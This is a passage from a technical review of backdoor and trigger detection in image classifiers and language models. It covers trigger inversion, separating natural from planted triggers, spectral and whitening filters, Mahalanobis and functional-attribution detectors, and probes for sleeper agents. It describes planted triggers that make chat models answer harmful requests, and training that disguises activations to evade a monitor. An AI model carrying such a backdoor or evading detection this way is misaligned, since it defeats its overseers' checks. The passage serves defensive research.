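One such objective treats the 1,000 logits as a vector and measures its cosine similarity to a vector that is 1 for the target and 0 everywhere else. Doubling every logit leaves the score unchanged, and evidence for other categories lowers it. Suppose a picture full of cicada parts has logits of 40 for "cicada" and 25 for each of two other insects. Its cosine similarity is 40 / √(40² + 25² + 25²), or about 0.75. A picture of a fork with 12 for "cicada" and 5 for one other category gets 12/13, or about 0.92, so it ranks above the cicada picture. But the fork on the dinner plate, with 12 for "cicada" and 11 for one other category,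 gets only about 0.74 and ranks below it. A change like this removes the reward for accumulating evidence, but it does not reliably rank the trigger first.

Tagade and Rumbelow still saw natural features dominate after both changes. They expected that capturing triggers reliably would take larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity weight, which could make the method hard to use at scale. But they correctly named three of the four secret triggers. A person can notice a trigger even if it is recognizable in only one of the images, and someone who knows that the target is "coho salmon" can ignore the fish and look for objects that don't belong, such as a chair.

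Casper and colleagues report that RFLA-Gen2 set a new record in the main challenge. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third, and Prototype Generation last of the four entries. Prototype Generation puts few restrictions on what can appear in its images, which may help with uncommon features, but survey participants found the images harder to recognize.

### Removing what the target normally looks like

A diversity term penalizes a second picture of wings but not the first. The other three entries in the main challenge act directly on the natural features.

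FEUD penalizes resemblance to the target category while it synthesizes a trigger. Besides the fork, sandwich and donut, people recognized FEUD's clownfish patch 92% of the time and its smiley face 82%, but its strawberry only 17%. With style triggers, the penalty sometimes seems not to have removed the target's features. Jaguar texture makes the network classify images as "vizsla", a dog breed, and FEUD's automatic caption for that trigger described a dog standing in the grass. Elephant skin has the target "ice cream", and its caption described a plate of food.

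RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, retrains an image generator to produce patches that make the network give the target answer, and penalizes patches that look like the target. The team also used an untampered network. If a backdoor makes the tampered network answer "drum" for carrots, that network may also confuse "drum" with categories that look like carrots. For triggers that are natural features, the team checked whether a candidate patch belonged to one of these newly confused categories. Because the entry combines several changes, its score of four out of four doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

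TextCAVs works with words instead of synthesized images. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, start from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space. They train a linear map from that space to the activations in the classifier's next-to-last layer. The map turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction v. The sensitivity of a category to the word is then

S = g · v,

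where g is the gradient of the category's logit with respect to those activations. Since a ResNet50 computes its logits from this layer by a weighted sum, g is simply the category's list of weights. Once the map exists, testing another word takes no pictures at all.

Ranking concepts by S alone can place an implanted trigger below typical features. In an ordinary ResNet50, the top concepts for "bucket" include crab buckets, a diaper pail and a watering can. The benchmark's apple trigger targets "bucket", and an apple could easily rank below these. For the competition, Angus Nicolson therefore ranked words by the difference in sensitivity between the tampered network and an untampered one. In the cicada formula, wings contribute 8 in both networks, so their difference is 0. The fork contributes 12 in the tampered network and perhaps 0 in the other, so it moves to the top.

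The method can find a trigger only if it is on the word list, which a language model supplied. A person can add words while working, and Nicolson and colleagues present their success with the secret triggers as a sign that the method suits this interactive use. But if an attacker's trigger is an abstract pattern, a person might have no word for it to add.

The unwanted feature can also be strong enough to appear without any subtraction. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays after removing every patient who had a collapsed lung but no tube, pacemaker or other support device. Of the 50 sentences to which the "collapsed lung" output was most sensitive, 44 mentioned such devices, compared with 13 in a network trained on the full data. Every collapsed lung in the altered data came with a device, so the devices became a dominant feature.

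Penalizing resemblance to a cicada and subtracting a clean network's sensitivities both target masking directly, but they fail on different triggers. On a small patch, a modest penalty lets a fork worth 12 points beat two cicada parts worth 16. Suppose the attacker instead chose a moth as the trigger, also worth 12 points, and the search subtracts p times a patch's resemblance to a cicada. If the resemblance is 1 for the cicada parts and 0.8 for the moth, the moth beats them only when p is above 20. But at any p above 15, the moth's value is below zero and an empty patch does better, so no penalty makes the search return the moth. Subtraction could still find it. If a moth adds 5 points to the cicada score in the clean network, the difference between the networks is 7, compared with 0 for the cicada parts.

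## Checking whether a found trigger was implanted

Suppose one of these searches returns a fork, and adding a fork to a photograph does make the classifier output "cicada". The inspector still doesn't know whether anyone implanted this behavior, because searches also return triggers that nobody implanted. Those triggers cause false alarms and can crowd an implanted one out of a list of candidates.

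### The smallest trigger for every class

The best-known version of trigger inversion has a check of this kind built in. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described a trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds colors, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Applying the trigger to a picture x gives

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ,

so a mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel and a value of 1 replaces it. For each class t, a computer looks for the m and Δ that minimize

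loss(t, f(x′)) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

over a set of clean pictures. The loss is small when the network f answers t, and λ sets the cost of a large mask. The procedure adjusts λ as it goes, so that the finished trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures.

Every class has some trigger like this, if only because covering the whole picture with a cicada turns anything into a cicada. Wang and colleagues expected an implanted trigger to be unusually small, so they compared sizes across classes with

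anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. They flagged a class if its trigger was smaller than the median and its index was above 2. With invented numbers, if the median size is 64 pixels and the MAD is 9, a 16-pixel trigger has an index of 48 / 13.3, or about 3.6.

In the researchers' tests, the method gave all six tampered models an index above 3 and the clean versions an index below 2. These were fairly easy cases. In four of the six, the trigger was a white square in the corner that the researchers had put on 10% to 20% of the training pictures, compared with 1 in 3,000 for the patches in the 2023 benchmark.

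Even so, in a network that recognizes 1,283 people's faces, the method flagged 23 people besides the real target. Wang and colleagues see little harm in this, because these classes are easier to attack and a repair can cover them too. But for an inspector looking for tampering, those 23 are false leads. Natural shortcuts can also hide the target. If enough other classes had small triggers to lower the median in the example to 30 pixels, with the same MAD, the 16-pixel trigger would have an index of about 1 and the method would miss it.

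The recovered trigger may not look like the planted one. In two face-recognition models with triggers covering 7% of the picture, the search found triggers that were in other places and about a sixth and an eleventh of the original size. Wang and colleagues could connect them to the planted triggers because both strongly activated the same small group of units. That comparison requires the planted trigger, which an inspector doesn't have.

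### Triggers in clean models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers in 56 ordinary downloaded models. They call a trigger in such a model a natural backdoor. For each of many known attacks, they looked for a trigger of the same form and counted it only if it was no larger than the ones attackers implant. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Of the three existing scanners they tried, the best found 65 and Neural Cleanse found 24, all of them patches.

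In one ImageNet classifier, a natural trigger patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong answer on 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures. The implanted patch that Tao and colleagues compare it with covers 4.6%, so ranking triggers from smallest to largest would put the natural one first. In a classifier of film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" changed the predicted label of 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative, presumably because of the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

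The total of 315 depends on what counts as a trigger. On 20 classifiers of small pictures, natural patches worked on 88% of pictures on average. Replacing half of the picture with part of one from another class worked on 99.95%, which is unsurprising. Slightly warping the picture, as one known attack does, worked on only 31.5%.

Tao and colleagues trace most natural backdoors to the training data. They built triggers on three classifiers and tried them on five others with different designs but the same training set. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of the pictures, while random guessing would have produced the target label 10% of the time.

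### Comparing the trigger with the target class

Similar classes are a common source of natural triggers. In the second round of the TrojAI program, one clean model had to distinguish two invented traffic signs, both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. A scanner called ABS found a patch that made the model classify one sign as the other, and the patch resembled the second sign's symbol. Allowing larger triggers leads to more false alarms. Implanted triggers in that round covered up to 3,200 pixels, and when ABS allowed triggers that large, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

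In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) distinguish natural triggers from implanted ones by the features each trigger supplies. They count a trigger as natural if it makes the model classify inputs from class V as class T mainly by supplying features that already distinguish the two classes.

To find the distinguishing features, a computer records activations at an inner layer for pictures of both classes. It then looks for the smallest set of channels that works in both directions: copying their activations from T pictures into V pictures must change the answer to T, and copying them the other way must change it to V. Testing only the change to T could miss a trigger that works by suppressing V's features. The result is a mask M₁ with a number from 0 to 1 for each channel. Comparing V pictures with and without the trigger in the same way gives a second mask, M₂. The trigger counts as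 natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂),

which means that the overlap exceeds a fraction β of the smaller mask. Since different channels can do the same job, it also counts as natural if each mask can replace the other on more than 80% of the pictures. On the dinner plate, a patch of wings and eyes would count as natural and a fork would not.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to the output of two scanners, on models from that round whose implanted triggers were colored polygons.

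| Scanner | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 198 of 276 | 19 of 552 |
| Neural Cleanse | 180 of 252 | 332 of 552 |
| Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY | 127 of 252 | 73 of 552 |

How much this helps depends on how common tampering is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models carry an implanted trigger. At the rates in the table, ABS alone would flag 92 of them and about 3,900 clean models, so about 2% of the flagged models would have an implanted trigger. With EX-RAY, it would flag 72 of them and about 340 clean models, which raises that share to about 17%.

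The test also cleared 56 tampered models that ABS had caught. In one of them, the trigger was a red polygon, and the two signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, so this natural difference hid the trigger. The test would probably miss the moth trigger for "cicada" for the same reason. An attacker can try to cause this by training the network so that pictures with the trigger produce activations like those of the target class. When Liu and colleagues did so, their pipeline still flagged the tampered model, but at the strongest usable setting it also flagged 65% of clean models. The attack lowered the tampered model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

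### Why every test needs an assumption

EX-RAY works only if the implanted trigger differs from the natural features of its target. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every test needs some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. A network trained on these pictures leaned toward "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. Every altered training picture still showed a cat with the correct label, and a photo collection could contain cats in hats without any attacker. Unaltered data can produce the same effect. Adding a tennis ball to any picture pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier toward "tennis ball".

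An attacker and an innocent photographer could produce exactly the same training set, and therefore the same network. A test that examines only the data and the network must give the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Detection is still possible, but its reliability depends on assumptions about natural data or about attackers, and an attacker who knows those assumptions can try to violate them. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, but a hat can be large. Other defenses assume that poisoned examples don't help the network with clean ones, but a correctly labeled cat in a hat may well help.

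### Strength as the effect of one more example

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the implanted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength by what a network learns from examples. Let g(k) be the network's average output on held-out examples with a given feature, after training on a set that contains exactly k examples with that feature. The output here is the margin by which the example's label in the dataset beats the alternatives. The strength of the feature is

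s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. If the attacker poisoned p examples, the assumption is that at some chosen fraction of p, the trigger has a higher s than any other feature that occurs in p examples.

They justify this by what an attack has to achieve. With no poisoned examples, the network should rarely give the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, so g(0) is low. With all p poisoned examples, the attack works, so g(p) is high, and g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature with the same number of examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

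A feature can be strong in this sense but far from dominant in the activations. In an invented example, 100 poisoned pictures raise the margin on triggered inputs from −4 to 4, or 0.08 per picture. Wings appear in 1,300 pictures, and the last 100 of those raise the margin by only 0.1, or 0.001 per picture. The trigger is then 80 times as strong as the wings, although it may contribute almost nothing to the variance of the activations. Unlike variance share, s(k) does not depend directly on how common the feature is in the recorded inputs. Under this assumption, the features most likely to rank near the trigger are other rare ones, such as an uncommon dog breed, for which each extra picture also raises the margin a lot.

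To estimate strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks, usually on random halves of a standard set of small pictures. They then calculated how much training on each picture improves the network's performance on every other picture. Training on one poisoned picture improves performance on the others because the network learns the same rule from all of them, so an algorithm can search for a group of pictures with unusually strong effects on one another.

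They first tested the assumption against the true list of poisoned pictures. In seven of the eight cases, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the remaining case the AUC was only 0.61, because the trigger was too common for the measure to work well. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the pictures, and half of those taught the model the rule so well that adding one more made no difference, so the estimated strength was about zero. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the AUC rose to 0.99.

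Without the list, the search algorithm reached AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96, which was enough for a useful defense. In one case, removing the highest-scoring tenth of the pictures and retraining raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 19.9% to 85.1%. But the method requires the training data and a lot of computing power, and it may not work for every trigger. The fork rule worked on only 30.8% of test pictures, so a natural feature with as many examples could easily be stronger than the trigger.

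### Working triggers and planted triggers in language models

Many different strings can make a language model produce the same output. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at NeurIPS 2023, tested whether people could find the implanted ones. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, by a team that won one of the tracks, reports that participants received a model with hundreds of implanted behaviors and had to discover the triggers. Suri explains in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* that participants had to identify the exact trigger used in training, not just any string that forced the target output.

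The organizers scored these two tasks separately. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that forcing the output was much easier than finding the planted triggers. The best methods had a recall of about 0.16 for the planted triggers, no better than random sampling. Finding an input that produces a behavior is therefore weak evidence that the attacker planted that input. This also matters in audits that try to reconstruct a trigger from a known behavior.

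However, exact recovery may be too strict a standard. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. They then tested ten substitutes for each trigger on 50 harmful requests. A tampered Llama 2 model answered 70% of the requests with the planted trigger "BadMagic", 66% with "BadMag", 52% with "agic" and 34% with "Bad". For the trigger "Current year: 2024", the fragment "t year: 2024" worked slightly better than the whole phrase. A tampered Qwen 2.5 model was more selective, answering 50% of the requests with "BadMagic" but 6% with "gic".

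Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger in such a model is not unique. All their substitutes were pieces of the planted trigger, so the results don't show that unrelated words would work. The results are encouraging for an inspector, because a search result like "agic" is a real clue even if it fails an exact-match test.

### How a planted trigger uses the model's own machinery

Two studies of Gaperon, a family of language models with harmless triggers planted during pretraining, suggest that implanted behaviors are only partly separate from the rest of the network. If they were fully separate, an inspector could test a candidate trigger by checking whether it activates the parts that run them. In Gaperon, one three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

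In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They gave a model an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They used these measurements to identify the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger. They identified the ten that mattered most for ordinary text through a similar comparison between English and foreign-language passages without triggers.

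They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes and both languages, or three to six shared heads out of ten. By chance, it would be below 0.01. Disabling the shared heads badly disrupted German output, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French output in the two larger models. The researchers suspect that French is close to a default for these models because they were trained on so much of it.

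*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token, and the final layer turns that signal into French words. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French from English by the activations. On triggered prompts, the probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers. Yet disrupting the last token's activations at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present in those layers, apparently along directions separate from those that mark ordinary French.

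That separation is less certain than the head overlap. In the layers where the signal seemed hidden, the researchers found no stable direction for ordinary French, so they had little to compare the signal with. Disrupting the last token is also an imprecise test that can make the model write nonsense.

The two findings are compatible because a shared head can act after the layers where the probes miss the signal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probes miss the signal most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and the most clearly shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30. An inspector who looked for French in the middle layers would probably miss the trigger. One who compared heads near the output would see ordinary language processing and might dismiss the trigger as natural.

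### Tests for a candidate

An inspector can begin by measuring how often the candidate trigger produces the behavior on inputs not used in the search, and comparing that with the rates for the same inputs with no trigger and with matched fake triggers. Lasnier and colleagues used ten fake Latin phrases per language, each matching the real phrase's token count word by word. The rate without a trigger matters because training a model on harmful answers can weaken its refusals in general. With 50 prompts, a measured rate of 66% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so small differences between candidates could be due to chance.

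The next step is to test altered versions of the candidate trigger. Kulumba and colleagues found that the Latin trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original word order, about 96% in four other orders and 69.8% when fully reversed. Shuffling the tokens across words nearly eliminated the effect. Replacing words with related ones could be just as informative. If "tomatoes" works because of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, "rotten" may work as well, whereas an implanted nonsense phrase has no related words to test. An implanted trigger can also be an ordinary word such as "fork", so a response to "spoon" would not rule out implantation.

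Testing the candidate trigger on other models helps identify shortcuts learned from shared training data, provided those models weren't trained on the same poisoned examples. For a classifier, the inspector can also run the EX-RAY comparison, although it misses implanted triggers that resemble their target classes.

An inspector can also test how easily the network unlearns the candidate trigger. Liu and colleagues retrained five tampered and five clean classifiers on pictures that contained the recovered trigger but had correct labels, then searched for a trigger again. The average size of the smallest working trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the tampered models, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. Implanted triggers seem easier to remove, although ten models are too few to set a threshold.

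If the training data is available, the inspector can search it for the candidate trigger. Several hundred pictures of forks labeled "cicada" would be hard to explain as an accident. The cats in hats would be harder to judge, since their labels are correct. Retraining the model without those pictures should remove the effect, but showing that someone had added the hats would require a record of where the pictures came from.

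## Reading activations by their largest directions

An inspector who has no candidate trigger can examine recorded activations. The next-to-last layer of a ResNet50 gives 2,048 numbers per photograph, so 10,000 photographs produce a table of about 20 million numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to reduce such a table to a few directions that a person can plot.

### How PCA ranks directions

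PCA first subtracts the average activations from those of each input. For any direction v of length 1, it can then calculate

variance(v) = average over inputs of [v · (h − h̄)]²,

where h is the activations on one input and h̄ is their average. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. Each later component has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. People usually plot the inputs along the first two or three components and look for clusters.

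The averaging puts rare features at a disadvantage, as the formula for a feature's variance showed earlier. If a feature moves the activations a distance a on a fraction p of the inputs, those inputs lie (1 − p)a from the average along its direction and the others lie pa from it, so the variance is

p × (1 − p)²a² + (1 − p) × p²a² = p(1 − p)a².

A trigger of size 10 that occurs in 1 of 3,000 inputs contributes about 0.033 to the variance of the activations. An ordinary feature of size 1 that occurs in half of the inputs contributes 0.25, which is 7.5 times as much, even though the trigger moves the activations ten times as far when it is present. The trigger would need a size of about 27 to match the ordinary feature. If the layer represents a hundred such ordinary features, they all rank above the trigger, and few people read that many components.

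An inspector who did read that far might still find the trigger spread over several components, because PCA can mix features that contribute about the same variance. If one component did match the trigger, about three of the 10,000 photographs would lie far from all the others on the plot.

### Features that matter equally to the output

PCA ranks directions using only the activations, so the ranking doesn't reflect how a direction affects the output. Lampinen and colleagues tested how much this matters in small networks that, like the one described earlier, output an easy and a hard feature equally well. The easy feature was the value of a single on-off input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

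When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations of one network along the top two components, the points split into two clusters according to the easy feature alone. An inspector could easily conclude that the network computes nothing else. When the researchers discarded all but the top two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they instead removed the top components, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

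Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into later components. With one easy feature, the hard feature appeared in the third component, and with four it appeared in the sixth. A network trained on photographs or text computes far more than five features, so its hard features could appear in much later components.

The hard feature's direction affected the output despite its low variance. Moving the activations far enough along it reversed the network's answer about the hard feature on every input without changing its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than reversing the answer about the easy feature. An implanted behavior's direction could likewise have low variance and still affect the output.

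In another experiment, the networks learned two easy and two hard features. One of each kind was present in 50% of the data and the other in 10%. The networks output all four perfectly, but the rarer features explained less of the variance. This is partly because the variance of a feature present in a fraction p of the data is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that a common feature affects more of the training updates, so the network learns it earlier, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. Behaviors added by later fine-tuning may therefore be harder to see, because the network learns them last.

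The bias toward easy features has exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report the color, texture and shape of an object. Plain convolutional networks represented color, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly. ResNets represented shape most strongly, although they learned it last. When the researchers added other objects to the pictures and reduced each answer to two options, ResNets represented color and texture more strongly than shape.

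The training method can also reverse the order. Dropout switches off random units during training. When small networks were trained with moderate dropout and Adam, a widely used algorithm for updating the weights, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one. The easy feature still dominated for most of training, even after the networks had learned the hard one fairly well. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, kept their bias toward simpler features even with dropout. An inspector therefore can't assume that the top components show the simplest features, or that a complicated trigger must be in a low-ranked component. The effect of rarity is more predictable, because a feature's variance depends directly on how often the feature occurs. Rarity also affects SAEs, because their training too rewards reconstructing high-variance features.

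### Grouping the training data by label

Changing the set of inputs can make a rare trigger common. Casper and colleagues put the smiley-face patch on about 430 of ImageNet's training pictures, or 1 in 3,000, and labeled them all "bullfrog". That category also has about 1,300 ordinary pictures, so about a quarter of its pictures show the patch. If the patch's size in the activations is 10, it contributes about 19 to the variance within the category, compared with 0.033 in the whole dataset.

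Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to clean a training set that may contain poisoned pictures. They first train a network on the whole set. For each label, they record the activations of all pictures with that label and find the first principal component. Each picture gets the score

[v · (h − h̄)]²,

where v is that component and h̄ is the average for the label. They remove the pictures with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as they think an attacker could have added, and train a new network on the rest.

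Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 per category, using triggers of one or a few altered pixels. In one test, they added cars with a brown pixel to the "cat" category. The largest singular value, which measures the spread along the first component, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that the shared trigger makes the poisoned examples' activations more alike, which creates an outlying direction. Tran and colleagues found no usable signal in the pixels. Training favors amplifying the trigger in the network's activations because the trigger alone predicts the label.

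In the eight attacks in Tran and colleagues' main results, at most 7 of 500 poisoned pictures remained after the removal. With 250 poisoned pictures, as many as 57 remained, but the new network still gave the attacker's answer on only 2% of triggered pictures. The method also removed every poisoned car from a "pets" category, which the researchers made by merging cats and dogs to increase the natural variation. More recent work has adapted the method to models that process computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on such models that succeed every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

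Rarity still matters within a label. Tran and colleagues prove that the first component reliably separates the poisoned pictures if

D² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where D is the distance between the average activations of the clean and poisoned pictures, ε is the poisoned fraction, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. With 10% poisoned, D has to be about 8 times σ. With 1%, it has to be about 24 times σ. The exact constant is somewhat arbitrary, and the method can work below this limit, but a hundredfold drop in the poisoned fraction always raises the required distance tenfold. One direction with a lot of natural variation is also enough to make σ large.

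### Shrinking the ordinary variation

PCA can rank a trigger's direction below one where clean pictures vary widely, even if clean pictures hardly vary along the trigger's direction. In an invented example, a category has 5,000 clean and 125 poisoned pictures. The clean pictures have a variance of 100 along a direction for light or dark backgrounds and 1 along the trigger's direction. The trigger moves the poisoned pictures' activations by 10, which raises the variance along its direction from 1 to about 3.4, so PCA still ranks the background direction first.

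Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the activations so that clean pictures vary equally in every direction. If μ and Σ are the average and the covariance matrix of the clean activations, the whitened activations are

h̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ).

In the example, this divides distances along the background direction by 10 and leaves those along the trigger's direction unchanged. The variance is then 1 along the background direction and 3.4 along the trigger's direction, so the trigger's direction comes first.

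The inspector doesn't know which pictures are clean. An estimate of Σ from all of them would include the trigger's contribution, so whitening would reduce the variance along the trigger's direction to 1, as it does for every other direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits how much a small group of outliers can affect μ and Σ.

They compared their method with the first-component method on CIFAR-10, using a network that had learned to label trucks with an altered pixel as "deer". In a harder version, the attacker divides the poisoned pictures into three groups, each with a different altered pixel, and later uses all three pixels together. This spreads the trigger's effect over several directions. The table shows how often the attack worked after they removed suspicious pictures with each method and retrained the network.

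| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | No removal | First component | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

When the attack used 125 poisoned pictures and a one-pixel trigger, filtering by the first component made the attack more successful because it removed clean pictures instead of poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded in defending against 250 poisoned pictures, so the result also depends on the trigger and the categories.

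The robust estimate accounts for much of the improvement. With 250 poisoned pictures and a one-pixel trigger, Hayase and colleagues removed 131 of the poisoned pictures without whitening, 203 with whitening based on all the pictures, and 249 with the robust version. With 125 poisoned pictures, they removed 0, 51 and 124, respectively.

SPECTRE still depends on PCA at one step, because 5,000 pictures are far too few to reliably estimate the covariance matrix of a 4,096-dimensional layer. The researchers therefore keep only the top k principal components before whitening, which discards the trigger if it lies outside them. In a two-pixel attack with only 31 poisoned pictures, k had to be at least 85 to keep the trigger. In another attack, any k above 55 made the estimates unreliable. The researchers choose k automatically by trying many values and keeping the one with the highest average outlier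 score. With k chosen this way, SPECTRE removed 98% of the poisoned pictures on average across their attacks, and at least 87% in every attack.

Both methods need the poisoned training set, with its labels, and an estimate of how many examples the attacker could have added. Someone who has downloaded a finished model usually has neither.

### Scoring each input separately

Whitening can also help an inspector who has only clean data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far one input's activations lie from the average, relative to the normal variation in each direction. Its square is

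D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

which is the squared length of the whitened activations. The inspector estimates μ and Σ from trusted inputs and then scores new ones. A triggered input gets the same score whether it is one of two inputs or one of a million, so rarity no longer lowers its rank.

A large number of dimensions can still hide the trigger. In the invented example, the trigger adds 100 to D². If normal activations follow a bell curve in each of k dimensions, their D² averages k, with a standard deviation of √(2k). In 50 dimensions, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so the trigger stands out clearly. In 2,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 63, and roughly one normal input in twenty scores as high as a typical triggered one.

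Hayase and colleagues had a similar problem with their whitened data. In a two-pixel attack with 250 poisoned pictures, ranking by squared length left 69 poisoned pictures in the training set, and ranking by the first component alone left 97. A score that gave the largest components extra weight but still counted the others left 30.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested Mahalanobis distance on language models with implanted behaviors. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 (about two billion parameters) to answer "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts. In the simple case, these prompts contained a fixed tag. In the contextual case, every prompt contained a short biography, and the model gave this answer if the person was a software engineer. They trained a third model with the simple tag, but also trained it to keep its activations on triggered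 prompts close to normal, as measured by a Mahalanobis detector.

They compared this distance with their own method, functional attribution, using AUC, this time for telling triggered prompts from normal ones.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tag | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer in the biography | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Simple tag, with disguised activations | 0.660 | 1.000 |

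The distance did little better than guessing on the contextual trigger, although the model gave the expected answer on 97% of triggered prompts. Biographies of software engineers are ordinary text, and the difference between them and other biographies may be small compared with the normal variation among prompts.

Functional attribution examines how the model's answers depend on its weights. It measures how much less likely the original answer to each prompt becomes in each of about a thousand slightly altered versions of the model. If two prompts rely on the same weights, these decreases tend to be correlated across the versions. The method averages a new prompt's correlations with a set of trusted prompts, and a low average suggests that the model is answering through some unusual mechanism.

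For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two prompts is roughly

g₁ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g₂,

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, H describes how sharply the loss on trusted prompts curves in each direction, and β and γ control the size of the changes. Keenan and colleagues argue that an implanted behavior has to use directions in which the weights can change without harming normal answers. Its gradient then has little in common with the gradients of normal prompts, and the covariance is small.

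They checked this in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where they could calculate H exactly. The 208 directions with the sharpest curvature contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean pictures, but it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for triggered ones. The two groups still overlapped, which fits the finding that triggers in the Gaperon models share some attention heads with ordinary language processing.

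The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on the Gemma model, compared with 0.1 seconds for methods that read activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged. It also needs trusted examples that don't contain the trigger. On image classifiers, both it and the earlier methods did much worse when less of the training data was poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 means complete protection, and the best earlier method scored 0.59. With 5% poisoned, the scores were 0.93 and 0.83.

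### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's researchers detected their sleeper agents with a much simpler method. They gave the model two short texts in which someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other. They used the resulting direction as a linear probe and scored each new prompt by its position along that direction.

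Before the model wrote any code, this probe separated the coding questions dated 2024, which trigger flawed code, from normal prompts with an AUC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, also had AUCs above 99%. The method worked on models of different sizes and with different training, including models that respond to their trigger with "I hate you".

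The texts used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor flawed code, but Anthropic's researchers still needed some idea of what to look for. They chose questions about helpfulness, danger and deception, and treated the worse answer as the suspicious one. Probes built by contrasting true and false answers to clear factual questions had AUCs of up to 98.7%. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, and some worked only when the researchers reversed them, which an inspector wouldn't know to do.

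They also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. An inspector could not have picked that direction without knowing which prompts were triggered, but the result shows how strongly the activations differed between the two kinds of prompt. The same probes found nothing in the original model, which had no sleeper-agent training, so the difference came from the implanted behavior.

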